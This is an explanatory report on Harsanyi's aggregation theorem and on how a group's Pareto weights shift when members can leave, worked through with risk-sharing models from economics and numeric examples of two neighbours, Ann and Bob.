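# Moving Pareto weights and Harsanyi's theorem: can a group whose members may leave have one utility function?

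## What does Harsanyi's theorem say about a group of subagents?

John Harsanyi proved his aggregation theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem is that if a group handles risk consistently and never overrides a judgement that all its members share, it must rank its options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights that stay the same whatever the options are.

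The group can be almost anything that chooses on behalf of several parties. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, lists a family, a country, the European Union, a person acting for her future selves, and an AI agent acting for several humans. He adds that some of these cases fit badly because, for example, a human mind may have preferences that it does not hold on behalf of any of its parts. In this report, each party is a subagent, or member, and the group, viewed as a single chooser, is a composite.

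Where Harsanyi's theorem applies, an observer who saw only the group's choices could not tell the group from one person with one utility function. But members of families and alliances can leave, and Harsanyi's premises include nothing about leaving.

### Lotteries, axioms and expected utility

The theorem concerns choice under risk. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. A mixture of two lotteries p and r, written αp + (1 − α)r, is the lottery that runs p with probability α and r with probability 1 − α.

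John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a ranking of lotteries can be expressed in numbers if it meets a few conditions. Hänni's version has four, including completeness, transitivity and continuity. Completeness means that the chooser can compare any two lotteries, with ties allowed. Transitivity means that if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. Continuity means that whenever q lies between p and r in the ranking, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

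The remaining condition, the independence axiom, is the most important. It requires that, for any lotteries p, q and r and any α above 0 and up to 1, p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r. Each mixture can be treated as the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The reasoning is that both mixtures give r on tails, so the choice between them should depend only on how p compares with q, the outcomes on heads.

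A ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the chooser prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value of u. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows how to build such a function, using fruit as an example. If someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, a banana can be given utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. If she finds a strawberry exactly as good as a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, then the strawberry has utility 0.7. Any lottery over fruit is then exactly as good to her as some chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut, and that chance of a banana is the lottery's expected utility.

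The end points are arbitrary. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that one can multiply u by any positive number and add any constant without changing the ranking, and that no other change keeps the expected-utility form. Hänni points out that the result is purely about behaviour, so nothing inside the chooser has to compute u or even have a concept of it. This is helpful for composites such as committees, which can behave like utility maximizers without any member computing u.

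### The theorem and why it holds

Suppose that each member ranks lotteries in line with the four axioms, that the composite does so too, and that all of them rank the same lotteries with the same probabilities. Suppose also that the composite respects unanimity, at least in the weak sense that when every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the composite. Then there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ such that

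U = w₁·u₁ + … + wₙ·uₙ + constant,

where U is the composite's utility function and u₁, …, uₙ are the members' utility functions. The numbers w₁, …, wₙ are the Pareto weights.

The signs of the weights depend on how strong a unanimity condition is assumed. Pivato compares the versions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the composite respects only shared indifference, some weights may be negative. If it also ranks p at least as high as q whenever every member does, no weight can be negative. If, in addition, it strictly prefers p whenever at least one member does and every other member ranks p at least as high as q, all the weights are positive. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, deliberately assumes only the indifference condition, so that a group may count a sociopath's wishes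 against an option. There is little reason to expect negative weights in an agreement that members enter voluntarily.

For a group of two members, Ann and Bob, we can draw the proof on a graph. Each lottery is a point, with Ann's expected utility, a, on the horizontal axis and Bob's, b, on the vertical. If two lotteries are at the same point, Ann and Bob are both indifferent between them, so by unanimity the composite is indifferent too. The composite's utility therefore depends only on the point, and we can write it as U(a, b).

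Let U(0, 0) = 0, U(1, 0) = w₁ and U(0, 1) = w₂. A lottery that leads to (1, 0) with probability a, and otherwise to (0, 0), corresponds to the point (a, 0). Because the composite maximizes expected utility, U(a, 0) = a·w₁. Similarly, U(0, b) = b·w₂.

We next compare two coin tosses. The first leads to (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second leads to (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Both have the expected value (a/2, b/2), so the composite must value them equally. Therefore ½U(a, b) = ½(w₁·a + w₂·b), and so U(a, b) = w₁·a + w₂·b. In the picture, the composite's indifference curves are parallel straight lines.

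This is essentially Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's argument. If each member's scale runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the weight w₁ measures how good the composite considers the outcome in which Ann gets her best and Bob his worst. The argument assumes that such lopsided outcomes exist. Harsanyi's proof needed a similar assumption, which he didn't make explicit until 1992.

Hänni's proof does not need it. He writes each utility function as a vector with one entry per outcome. If the composite's vector were not a combination of the members' vectors and a constant vector, it would have a component at right angles to all of them. Shifting probability slightly in that direction would leave every member indifferent but would matter to the composite, which contradicts unanimity. This proof is more general, but the weights need not be unique.

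The essay *Harsanyi's trick* objects that the premises are much stronger than they look. Each seems harmless alone, but together they require the composite to value a 50-50 gamble between two points exactly as it values the point halfway between them. Suppose one fair coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both win a prize or neither does, while another decides which one of them wins. Each member has a 50% chance of winning either way, so the composite must be indifferent between the tosses, even though only the second leaves one member better off than the other. A group that dislikes unequal outcomes for their own sake will reject this. The objection doesn't invalidate the proof, but it is a reason not to treat the premises as mere technicalities.

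Another well-known objection comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism, because utility numbers built from choices among lotteries need not measure well-being. That is a serious problem for someone who wants a moral theory, but it matters less for subagents, because numbers that represent choices are enough to determine whether a composite behaves like one maximizer.

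Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to share the same probabilities, which is restrictive. Mongin and Pivato stress that the theorem does not extend well to the case economists regard as standard, where each person has her own subjective probabilities.

### Two claims that often go under one name

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, credit Harsanyi with the different-sounding claim that when several principals share the same beliefs, an efficient policy for an agent acting on their behalf maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, describe the theorem in the same way. The claim is true, but its premises differ from Harsanyi's. Critch and Russell's lemma assumes only that the agent may pick a policy at random at the outset, and it contains no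 group ranking.

The preference theorem, which is Harsanyi's, starts from a composite that ranks all lotteries and gives one set of weights for the whole ranking. As Pitis puts it, the aggregation is context-free. The frontier result starts from a set of attainable utilities, with one point for each thing the group could do. If the set is closed and convex, every efficient point in it maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities with nonnegative weights. A point is efficient if no other attainable point is better for one member and at least as good for the rest. Allowing lotteries makes the set convex, because a mixture of two options lies on the straight line between them.

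This is because no attainable point lies above and to the right of an efficient one, so a straight line can pass through the efficient point with the whole attainable set on one side. The slope of that supporting line gives the weights.

The converse needs more care, as *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows. Suppose Ann can get at most 10, and both (10, 5) and (10, 2) are attainable, with Ann's utility listed first. If all the weight is on Ann, both points maximize the weighted sum, although (10, 2) is inefficient. Strictly positive weights rule out such points, but they also miss some efficient ones. To capture all the efficient points and no others, Che and colleagues maximize in rounds, first one weighted sum and then another among the points that tie, with every weight positive in the last round. The later version of the work, *“Near” weighted utilitarian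 characterizations of Pareto optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024), shows that a group ranking of this kind satisfies the usual axioms for weighted sums if continuity is weakened.

A small example shows how much the two results differ. Ann and Bob's composite sometimes faces menu A and sometimes menu B. Each menu offers two outcomes and every lottery between them, and the composite always picks the 50-50 lottery.

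| | Outcomes on offer (Ann, Bob) | Composite's pick | Sum that the pick maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu A | (12, 0) and (0, 4) | (6, 2) | 1·Ann + 3·Bob |
| Menu B | (4, 0) and (0, 12) | (2, 6) | 3·Ann + 1·Bob |

Both picks are efficient, and each maximizes a weighted sum, as the frontier result implies. They are also the points that Nash bargaining selects if disagreement leaves both members with nothing. But Bob's weight is three times Ann's on menu A and a third of hers on menu B, and no single pair of positive weights fits both. With the weights from menu A, (0, 12) scores 36 and (2, 6) scores 20, so the composite would take (0, 12) from menu B instead of (2, 6). By the preference theorem, the composite therefore has no ranking of all lotteries that obeys the axioms and respects unanimity.

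The shifting weights also lower both members' expected utility. If a fair coin decides which menu the composite will face, picking the even lottery each time gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 4 each. A composite with equal weights would take (12, 0) from A and (0, 12) from B, which gives them 6 each. Before the toss, both members prefer equal weights. So a rule can be efficient on every menu but inefficient as a policy across menus. Hänni draws the same distinction in a footnote, noting that once there are probabilities over the choices a group will face, one can impose a stricter efficiency condition on its whole policy.

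### What the theorem leaves open

Equal weights came out well in the example only because the two menus mirror each other. The theorem guarantees that weights exist but doesn't determine what they should be. The weights also depend on the units of each member's utility. Doubling Ann's utility scale halves her weight and leaves every choice the same. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that no version of the theorem can deliver equal weights unless the scales themselves are meaningful. Mongin and Pivato mention a line of work that sets the scales by convention, rescaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1 before adding. For a composite that forms by agreement, though, it seems more natural to let the members negotiate the weights. The weights they agree on before any uncertainty resolves are the initial weights.

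The theorem also doesn't address whether members will go along with the ranking later. In the coin example, Bob gladly agrees to equal weights before the toss. If the coin then selects menu A, the agreement gives Ann 12 and Bob nothing, so Bob would rather leave if leaving would get him even 1. A ranking of lotteries doesn't include time or the option to leave, so whether the plan survives depends on whether anything holds Bob to his promise. Economists call it limited commitment when only members' own interest in staying holds them to an agreement.

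### Three meanings of "one utility function"

Because plans unfold over time, the claim that a composite has one utility function is ambiguous. On the weakest reading, there are initial weights for which the whole plan, covering what to do after every possible history, maximizes the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities among all plans open to the group. This condition is easy to meet, since by the frontier result every efficient plan meets it if the set of attainable utilities is closed and convex.

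A stronger reading requires one objective at every date. After each history, the rest of an efficient plan maximizes a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities from then on, and the weights in this sum are called the current weights. A composite has one objective at every date if its current weights always equal its initial weights. If the members share probabilities, discount the future at the same rate and cannot leave, then a plan with one objective at the start also has one at every later date. If some later part of the plan did not maximize the sum with the initial weights, the group could replace that part with one that did, and this would raise the total at the start.

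Pitis has an example in which the two readings differ even though nobody can leave. A person's composite has two members, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the play member, who discounts each further day by half. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work member, who discounts each further day by a tenth. With equal weights, the best plan is to play for one day and then work forever, which scores 3.20. Playing for two days and then working forever scores 3.18, and working forever from the start scores 3.00.

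On the second day, the remainder of that plan maximizes 0.5·play + 0.9·work, because a day of discounting has reduced the play member's weight more than the work member's. If the person instead resets the weights to equal each morning, one more day off always looks best, so she plays forever, which scores 1.00, the worst of the four. This is a failure of dynamic consistency, which means carrying out at each later point the plan judged best at the start. She would have kept to the original plan if she had let the weights change from day to day instead of holding them equal.

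On the most demanding reading, the composite has one function for every menu, meaning that a single U over lotteries exists such that the composite always picks an option with the highest expected U. Harsanyi's premises describe this case, but choices from a single menu are poor evidence for it. According to a lemma in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), if the members' preferences over a menu are diverse enough, every expected-utility ranking of that menu is some linear combination of the members' utilities, though possibly with negative weights. The test is therefore to change the menu and see whether the old weights still predict the composite's choice. Ann and Bob's composite looks like a weighted-sum maximizer on menu A alone and on menu B alone, and only comparing the two shows that it doesn't have one function for every menu.

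## Why do the weights move when members can leave?

A composite can keep a member who is free to leave only by offering her at least as much as she could get elsewhere. Sometimes the weights she agreed to at the start would give her less. In an efficient agreement, her weight then rises by just enough to keep her, and it stays up after she is no longer tempted to leave.

Economists worked this out in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly for workers and firms, and for villagers who help each other through bad years with no court to enforce their promises. The village case is easier to follow, so Ann and Bob are now neighbours with unreliable incomes.

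### The problem Ann and Bob face

At each date, forever, Ann and Bob each receive a random income of a perishable good. They can't save or borrow elsewhere, so they can only give some of the good to each other. Both are risk-averse because an extra unit adds less utility the more they already have, so each prefers a steady amount to a gamble with the same average. Both therefore gain from an arrangement in which whoever receives more at a given date gives some to the other.

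A plan specifies, after every history of incomes, how much Ann consumes (c₁) and how much Bob consumes (c₂). The two amounts add up to total income. Member i values the plan at

Uᵢ = E[uᵢ(cᵢ at date 1) + β·uᵢ(cᵢ at date 2) + β²·uᵢ(cᵢ at date 3) + …],

where E stands for the expected value and β, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience.

At each date, both members see the incomes, and either may then leave. A member who leaves gets the outside option, which here means living on their own income forever. The participation constraint requires that, after every history, the rest of the plan be worth at least as much to each member as the outside option.

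In *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, Kocherlakota (1993) derives the consequence of leaving, which is living on one's own income forever, rather than assuming it. He models a game in which two people can give each other any amount at every date. Either can always stop giving, so no arrangement that rests on self-interest can leave anyone worse off than living on their own income. If each expects nothing from the other, giving nothing is the best reply, so the threat to end all sharing is credible. A plan is therefore self-enforcing exactly when it satisfies both members' participation constraints after every history.

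*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) gives the fullest treatment of the two-member problem. It also allows for direct penalties, such as a reprimand from the village council. If the penalties are heavy enough, Ann and Bob are never tempted to leave, and the outcome is the same as under a binding contract.

The composite's problem is to

maximize λ₁·U₁ + λ₂·U₂, subject to each member's participation constraint after every history,

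where λ₁ and λ₂ are the initial weights. With positive weights, the solution is constrained-efficient, which means that no other plan satisfying all the constraints is better for one member without being worse for the other.

Varying the initial weights traces out all the constrained-efficient plans because the set of self-enforcing plans is convex, which the frontier result also required. If Ann and Bob average the transfers in two self-enforcing plans, each gets at least the average of the two plans' utilities, because they are risk-averse. Their outside options haven't changed, so the constraints still hold. This argument depends on outside options that the plan cannot alter. If members could store goods, leaving would be worth more to those who had stored more, and Ligon and colleagues warn that the set might then not be convex.

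### How a temptation turns into weight

Suppose first that nobody can leave. The composite then divides each date's income so that λ₁·u₁′(c₁) = λ₂·u₂′(c₂), where u′(c) is marginal utility, the utility added by a little more consumption. If one side were larger, shifting some of the good to that member would raise the weighted sum. The ratio u₁′(c₁)/u₂′(c₂) therefore equals λ₂/λ₁ at every date. Economists call this full insurance. Ann's consumption depends on total income and the initial weights, but not on whether she or Bob earned the income.

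We can bring in the participation constraints by giving each one a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier μᵢ(h) on member i's constraint after history h is never negative, and it measures how much the weighted sum would rise if that constraint were slightly looser. A constraint binds when its multiplier is positive, and a constraint that makes no difference to the plan has a multiplier of zero. In the full expression that the composite maximizes, the slack in the constraint after a history h at date t is multiplied by βᵗ⁻¹·Pr(h)·μᵢ(h), where Pr(h) is the probability of the history.

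Ann's utility from consumption at one such history h appears in three places. The original objective gives it the coefficient βᵗ⁻¹·Pr(h)·λ₁, and her constraint at h adds βᵗ⁻¹·Pr(h)·μ₁(h). Her constraints at earlier dates also include it, because the prospect of what she would get at h was part of her reason for staying. Let g be an earlier history, at date k, that leads to h. The constraint at g has the factor βᵏ⁻¹·Pr(g)·μ₁(g), and within it the utility at h has the further factor βᵗ⁻ᵏ·Pr(h given g). The product is βᵗ⁻¹·Pr(h)·μ₁(g).

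Every term therefore has the common factor βᵗ⁻¹·Pr(h). What remains is Ann's current weight,

M₁ = λ₁ + the sum of her multipliers at all dates up to and including the present one,

and Bob's current weight M₂ has the same form. The best division of today's income now satisfies M₁·u₁′(c₁) = M₂·u₂′(c₂), or

u₁′(c₁)/u₂′(c₂) = M₂/M₁.

This is the full-insurance condition with current weights in place of initial ones. Each time a member's constraint binds, its multiplier is permanently added to that member's weight.

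The derivation follows *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 1998), which treats a more general partnership that also invests in a joint project. Marcet and Marimon stress that the extra weight rewards the tempted member on many dates, not only on the date of the temptation. Ann is risk-averse, so Bob gives up less to raise her utility by a given amount if he spreads the gift over time than if he gives it all at once.

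The extra weight also complicates solving such problems. In ordinary dynamic programming, today's best action depends only on today's circumstances. That fails here because what Ann will accept today depends on what the plan gives her later. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) solves this by adding a variable that summarizes the past multipliers. Today's incomes and the inherited weights are then enough to determine today's split.

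Weights alone are not always enough to keep everyone in the group, which is why the members have to be risk-averse. Marimon and Werner (2021), in *The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability*, adapt an example by Messner and Pavoni with linear utilities. For illustration, suppose Ann and Bob divide 10 units at every date, and Bob could secure 4 units per date by leaving while Ann could secure nothing. Ann's initial weight is 2 and Bob's is 1. An efficient plan gives Ann 6 and Bob 4 at every date, and Bob's weight rises to 2 to support it. But once the weights are equal, every division of the 10 units yields the same weighted sum. A composite choosing by the weights alone could therefore give Ann all 10 units at every date, always planning to compensate Bob later, and Bob would leave.

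Marimon and Werner solve the problem by tracking the utility promised to each member as well as the weights. The problem doesn't arise when members are strictly risk-averse, because each pair of weights then determines exactly one division.

### The interval rule

Only the ratio of the weights affects the split, so we can follow one number, x = M₁/M₂, Ann's weight relative to Bob's. Ligon and colleagues prove that x follows the same rule in every constrained-efficient plan. Each state, meaning each possible pair of incomes, has an interval of permitted ratios that doesn't change over time. When a new state occurs, x stays the same if it lies inside that state's interval. If x is below the interval, it rises to the lower end, and if it is above, it falls to the upper end.

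At the lower end Ann is just willing to stay, and at the upper end Bob is. Kocherlakota shows that they can't both be at their limit in the same state. If Ann is just willing to stay, she consumes no more than her own income today, because the plan's future is worth at least as much to her as a future alone. The same goes for Bob. If both were at their limit, each would consume exactly their own income and neither would gain anything from the plan's future, which is impossible if sharing has any value. So at most one weight rises at a time, and it rises only until the tempted member is willing to stay.

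The rule first appeared in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988), which models a risk-averse worker and a risk-neutral firm. Either can renege at no cost and trade labour at a fluctuating market wage instead. The contract wage changes only when it has to, and then by "the smallest amount necessary to bring it into the current interval". Contract wages are therefore sticky and vary less than the market wage.

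Thomas and Worrall's later survey, *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (2007), proves the rule without multipliers. Suppose there is no discounting or uncertainty about next year, and a contract pays a worker with logarithmic utility 12 this year and 8 next year. Suppose also that the firm would not want to quit next year. Raising next year's wage by 0.08 and cutting this year's by 0.12 leaves the worker about as well off, because each change is 1% of the wage, and saves the firm 0.04. The worker has even less reason to quit next year, and the firm was not close to quitting, so the new contract is still self-enforcing. The old contract was therefore inefficient. It follows that an efficient wage falls only when the firm would otherwise quit. The same argument in reverse shows that it rises only when the worker would otherwise quit.

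Ann might accept a worse split today than the lower end of an interval gives her if the plan made it up to her later, so the ends are not quite the limits of what the members would tolerate. Ligon and colleagues point out that such a plan would be possible but wasteful, since it would make her consumption less smooth than it needs to be.

Under this rule, x still reflects the effect of some earlier date as long as it stays inside the intervals. When a constraint binds, x jumps to an end point that depends only on the present state, so what happened before no longer matters.

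Kocherlakota (1996) argues in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* that this particular dependence on history can help economists distinguish a lack of commitment from other reasons people insure each other imperfectly, such as hidden information.

### An example with three states

Let Ann and Bob both have logarithmic utility, u(c) = ln c. Their incomes always total 2 and are (1.5, 0.5), (1, 1) or (0.5, 1.5), with Ann's listed first. Each outcome has probability 1/3, independently from date to date. The discount factor is 0.74, and the initial weights are equal. Marginal utility is 1/c, so the consumption ratio equals the weight ratio, c₁/c₂ = M₁/M₂.

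A member living alone gets an average utility of (ln 1.5 + ln 1 + ln 0.5)/3 = −0.096 per date. Getting that average at every date from the next one on is worth −0.273 today. A member who leaves therefore gets ln 1.5 − 0.273 = 0.133 if today's income is 1.5, −0.273 if it is 1, and −0.966 if it is 0.5.

Full insurance would give each of them 1 unit at every date, which is worth exactly 0. That is less than 0.133, so whoever has the high income would leave. Uneven but constant splits are no help either. Kocherlakota proves that in a symmetric case like this one, if any constant split is self-enforcing, the even split is too. (With a discount factor above about 0.81 the even split would hold, and the weights would never move.)

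So the member with the high income has to get more than 1. Call the amount a, and suppose that this member remains the favoured one when incomes are equal, until the other has a high income. Let F be the value of the plan to the favoured member, today included, and let G be its value to the other. At the next date the favoured member keeps that position with probability 2/3 and loses it with probability 1/3. Hence

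F = ln a + 0.74·(⅔F + ⅓G) and G = ln(2 − a) + 0.74·(⅓F + ⅔G).

If a is 1.10, F is 0.114, too low to keep the member with the high income in the group. F reaches the required 0.133 when a is about 1.12. The other member then consumes about 0.88, so the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's is 1.12/0.88, or about 1.27, when Ann is favoured, and 0.88/1.12, or about 0.79, when Bob is.

The other member must also want to stay. At a = 1.1204, staying gives that member G = −0.189. Leaving on a low income would yield −0.966, which is much worse. The comparison is closer when incomes are equal, since the less favoured member has to hand over 0.12 despite having earned just as much. Leaving would then yield −0.273, which is still worse than staying.

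The same kind of calculation gives the complete intervals:

| Incomes (Ann, Bob) | Lowest weight ratio, Ann/Bob | Highest weight ratio, Ann/Bob |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.27 | 3.00 |
| (1, 1) | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 0.33 | 0.79 |

Both 1.27 and 0.79 lie inside the interval for equal incomes, which confirms that the split stays put when incomes are equal. The intervals for the two unequal states don't overlap, so the ratio has to move each time the high income passes from one member to the other. Five dates might go like this:

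| Date | Incomes (Ann, Bob) | Consumption (Ann, Bob) | Current weights (Ann, Bob) | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | None |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.12, 0.88) | (1.27, 1) | Ann gives 0.38 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1.12, 0.88) | (1.27, 1) | Bob gives 0.12 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.88, 1.12) | (1.27, 1.62) | Bob gives 0.38 |
| 5 | (1, 1) | (0.88, 1.12) | (1.27, 1.62) | Ann gives 0.12 |

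At dates 1, 3 and 5 Ann and Bob have the same incomes, face the same prospects and have the same outside options, yet they divide the total in three different ways. They split it evenly until their incomes first differ, and never do so again. At any later date with equal incomes, the split favours whoever was rich most recently.

The weights never fall. At date 4 Ann's weight stays at 1.27, but it falls relative to Bob's, which rises to 1.62. If the high income keeps passing back and forth between them, both weights will grow without limit while their ratio alternates between the same two values.

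### Loans without a ledger

The arrangement looks a lot like credit. Bob has a bad year, receives 0.38, and then pays back 0.12 whenever incomes are equal. Ligon and colleagues call this quasi-credit and describe how it differs from credit. If Bob has another bad year before he has repaid much, he receives the same 0.38 again and owes no more than before. If he becomes rich, his remaining debt is cancelled, and Ann becomes the one who pays when incomes are equal.

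With three possible incomes per member, repayment can outweigh insurance. Suppose that Ann has a high income and Bob a low one, and that at the next date Ann's income is medium and Bob's is low again. Bob is still poorer, so under full insurance with equal weights Ann would help him. But Ligon and colleagues show that for some discount factors Bob pays Ann. He is repaying her earlier help, though an observer who knew only the current incomes would think that the composite was taking unfairly from its poorer member.

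Larger groups work in much the same way. As long as two members are both unconstrained, the ratio of their marginal utilities stays constant, whatever happens to everyone else. When a third member's constraint binds, that member's gain comes from the unconstrained members. If all members have the same constant relative risk aversion, a standard assumption that includes logarithmic utility, the unconstrained members' shares of consumption shrink in the same proportion, and no one's share falls merely as a punishment for bad luck.

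The members don't have to be households. Ligon and colleagues note that Dixit, Grossman and Gul's model of political compromise has a similar structure. Two parties take turns holding the power to divide a fixed pie, and in an efficient equilibrium each party's share reflects its past support as well as its present strength.

Some evidence suggests that people share risk this way. Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to six years of data on 106 households in three villages in southern India. They compared it with full insurance, no insurance, and a version of limited commitment in which transfers ignore history. The history-dependent model's predictions correlated best with actual consumption in all three villages, and it could fully account for how consumption responded to changes in income. It was worse at explaining differences between households, because the wealthier ones consumed less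 than it predicted.

The model doesn't allow saving, so the researchers also had to scale incomes down until total income matched total consumption, even though recorded income in one village was more than twice recorded consumption in some years. The results support the idea that history affects who gets what, but they are weaker evidence for the exact rule.

### Why the members don't renegotiate

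At date 3 Bob complains that he has to give Ann 0.12 because of something that happened at date 2, even though he has earned as much as she has. Why don't they cancel the old obligation and start again with an even split?

After every history, the rest of a constrained-efficient plan is itself constrained-efficient. Suppose instead that after some history another self-enforcing continuation were better for Ann and no worse for Bob. If the plan used that continuation, every participation constraint from that date on would hold, because the continuation is self-enforcing. The earlier constraints would hold too, because each member counts future utility as a reason to stay, and nobody's future utility would have fallen. But Ann's utility at the start would be higher and Bob's no lower, so the original plan could not have been constrained-efficient.

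Any change that Bob proposes at date 3 must therefore hurt Ann, unless it makes no difference to either of them. Resetting the weights to equal would raise the plan's value to Bob from −0.189 to −0.018 and lower its value to Ann from 0.133 to −0.018, so Ann will refuse. She gave up 0.38 at date 2 partly because she expected to be favoured at dates like this one. If the members always reset the weights when incomes were equal, she would have demanded more then.

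The threat behind the plan is harder to defend. If Ann breaks her promise, living apart is bad for Bob as well, so both have good reason to make up. If Ann expects a reconciliation on easy terms, the prospect of living alone won't deter her from breaking it.

Ligon and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the punishment. After Ann breaks a promise, the two keep sharing, but under the constrained-efficient plan that is worst for her in the current state. In the example, that plan gives her exactly what she would have had alone, so it deters her just as well. Bob won't agree to soften it, because no self-enforcing plan could give him more. This satisfies a condition game theorists call weak renegotiation-proofness, and other economists have established stronger versions for closely related models.

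All this depends on both members seeing everything that matters. Suppose instead that Ann's income is hidden, and that the plan attaches unpleasant consequences to reports of a bad year to discourage false ones. After an honest report, both members might prefer to drop those consequences. But if Ann knew in advance that they would, she would have a reason to lie in good years. An improvement after the fact can thus violate a constraint at an earlier date. This can't happen with participation constraints, because what a member gets by leaving is fixed, whereas the terms of the plan determine what both a liar and an honest member get.

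Bloise and Siconolfi (2021), in *A Negishi Approach to Recursive Contracts*, confirm the problem and describe efficient contracts as weighted sums whose weights have to adjust over time. Their framework covers both limited commitment and private information. With private information, they construct a contract that is efficient at the start but later leaves the members in a position they could all improve on.

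## Is the composite still maximizing a fixed weighted sum?

The composite maximizes a fixed weighted sum when it chooses the plan, but usually not afterwards. At the start, Ann and Bob's plan has the highest equally weighted sum among all the plans that neither of them would ever abandon. Once a participation constraint has bound, the rest of the plan is best only under the current weights. The same transfers also solve a problem with no participation constraints, in which the weights depend on past incomes. These descriptions all fit what Ann and Bob do, but they give different predictions if leaving becomes more attractive or incomes become riskier.

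### Fixed weights at the start

Participation constraints rule out some plans, but any average of self-enforcing plans is also self-enforcing. The frontier result therefore still applies, and every constrained-efficient plan maximizes some fixed weighted sum.

Suppose incomes are equal at date 1. One self-enforcing plan favours Ann straight away, so she consumes 1.12 until Bob first has a high income. This plan is worth 0.133 to her and −0.189 to Bob. The mirror-image plan favours Bob. Averaging their consumption under the two plans gives each member 1 until their incomes first differ, after which the two plans are identical. The averaged plan is worth −0.018 to each member, which is better than −0.028, the midpoint of 0.133 and −0.189. The frontier therefore bulges outwards between the two original plans. Equal initial weights select the averaged plan.

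Ligon and colleagues prove that the frontier is strictly curved whenever at least one member is strictly risk-averse. In other settings the frontier can have dents, and maximizing a weighted sum may then give a higher value than the members can achieve. Bloise and Siconolfi show that the members can close this gap by making their plan depend on a random signal that everyone observes, such as a coin toss.

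So the composite starts with the same kind of objective as in Harsanyi's theorem, and limited commitment only reduces the set of plans it can choose from. The plan that Ann and Bob adopt scores about −0.05 on this objective before they know their first incomes, compared with 0 for the permanent even split, which they can't sustain.

### Current weights afterwards

Ann was rich at date 2. At date 3 she and Bob have equal incomes, and the current weights are 1.27 for her and 1 for him. They could continue with the plan or start again with an even split. The table shows each option's score under each set of weights.

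| Option at date 3 | Value to Ann | Value to Bob | Sum with initial weights (1, 1) | Sum with current weights (1.27, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the plan | 0.133 | −0.189 | −0.056 | −0.020 |
| Start again | −0.018 | −0.018 | −0.037 | −0.042 |

Starting again is better under the initial weights, but continuing is better under the current weights. Economists often imagine a planner, an official who chooses for the whole group. A planner who used the initial weights to promise Ann an advantage at the start would cancel it if they re-optimized with the same weights at date 3.

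With fixed weights, the composite is time-inconsistent. By date 3 Ann has already handed over the 0.38 that the promise was meant to secure, so under equal weights keeping the promise looks like a pure loss. Marcet and Marimon show in a 2009 draft that a planner who re-optimizes will follow the original plan if she adds to each member's weight the multipliers from that member's past temptations to leave. Changing the weights therefore allows the composite to be dynamically consistent.

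If Ann foresees that the planner will start again whenever incomes are equal, she will leave at date 2 instead of waiting until date 3. Staying would give her 1.12 when she is rich, 0.88 when Bob is rich and 1 otherwise, which is worth only 0.100 to her at date 2, and she can get 0.133 by leaving.

Brendon and Ellison (2015), in *Time-Consistent Institutional Design*, trace the inconsistency to the choice of promises. Once the promises for every date are given, planners at different dates agree on how best to keep them. They disagree about which promises to make, because each wants to bind her successors without being bound by the promises she inherits. So no sequence of promises can be best for both the first planner and every later one.

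### What resetting would cost

Ann and Bob could instead agree openly that equal incomes always restore an equal split. The member with the high income would then need more at once, because there would be no favourable treatment later. Let a be the amount this member consumes. Each member can expect an average utility of (ln a + ln 1 + ln(2 − a))/3 at every later date, so the participation constraint is

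ln a + (0.74/0.26)·(ln a + ln(2 − a))/3 ≥ 0.133.

At a = 1.12 the left side is 0.100, the shortfall that made Ann leave. The constraint holds once a reaches about 1.18.

| Arrangement | Consumption when incomes differ (richer, poorer) | Consumption when incomes are equal | Average utility per date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance (not self-enforcing) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Moving weights | 1.12, 0.88 | 1.12 for the member who was rich last, 0.88 for the other | −0.007 |
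| Resetting | 1.18, 0.82 | 1, 1 | −0.011 |
| Living alone | 1.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | −0.096 |

The averages are the same for both members, so moving weights are better for both, even though resetting produces an exactly even split at a third of all dates and moving weights almost never do. The loss from an uneven split grows roughly with the square of its gap from the even split, so a gap of 0.12 at every date causes a smaller average loss than a gap of 0.18 at two dates out of three.

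Moving weights are also at least as good as resetting for each member, whatever happens at date 1. If incomes are equal, both members prefer moving weights. If Ann is rich, she is indifferent between staying and leaving under either arrangement, so Bob gets the whole benefit. The plan is worth −0.189 to him with moving weights and −0.224 with resetting.

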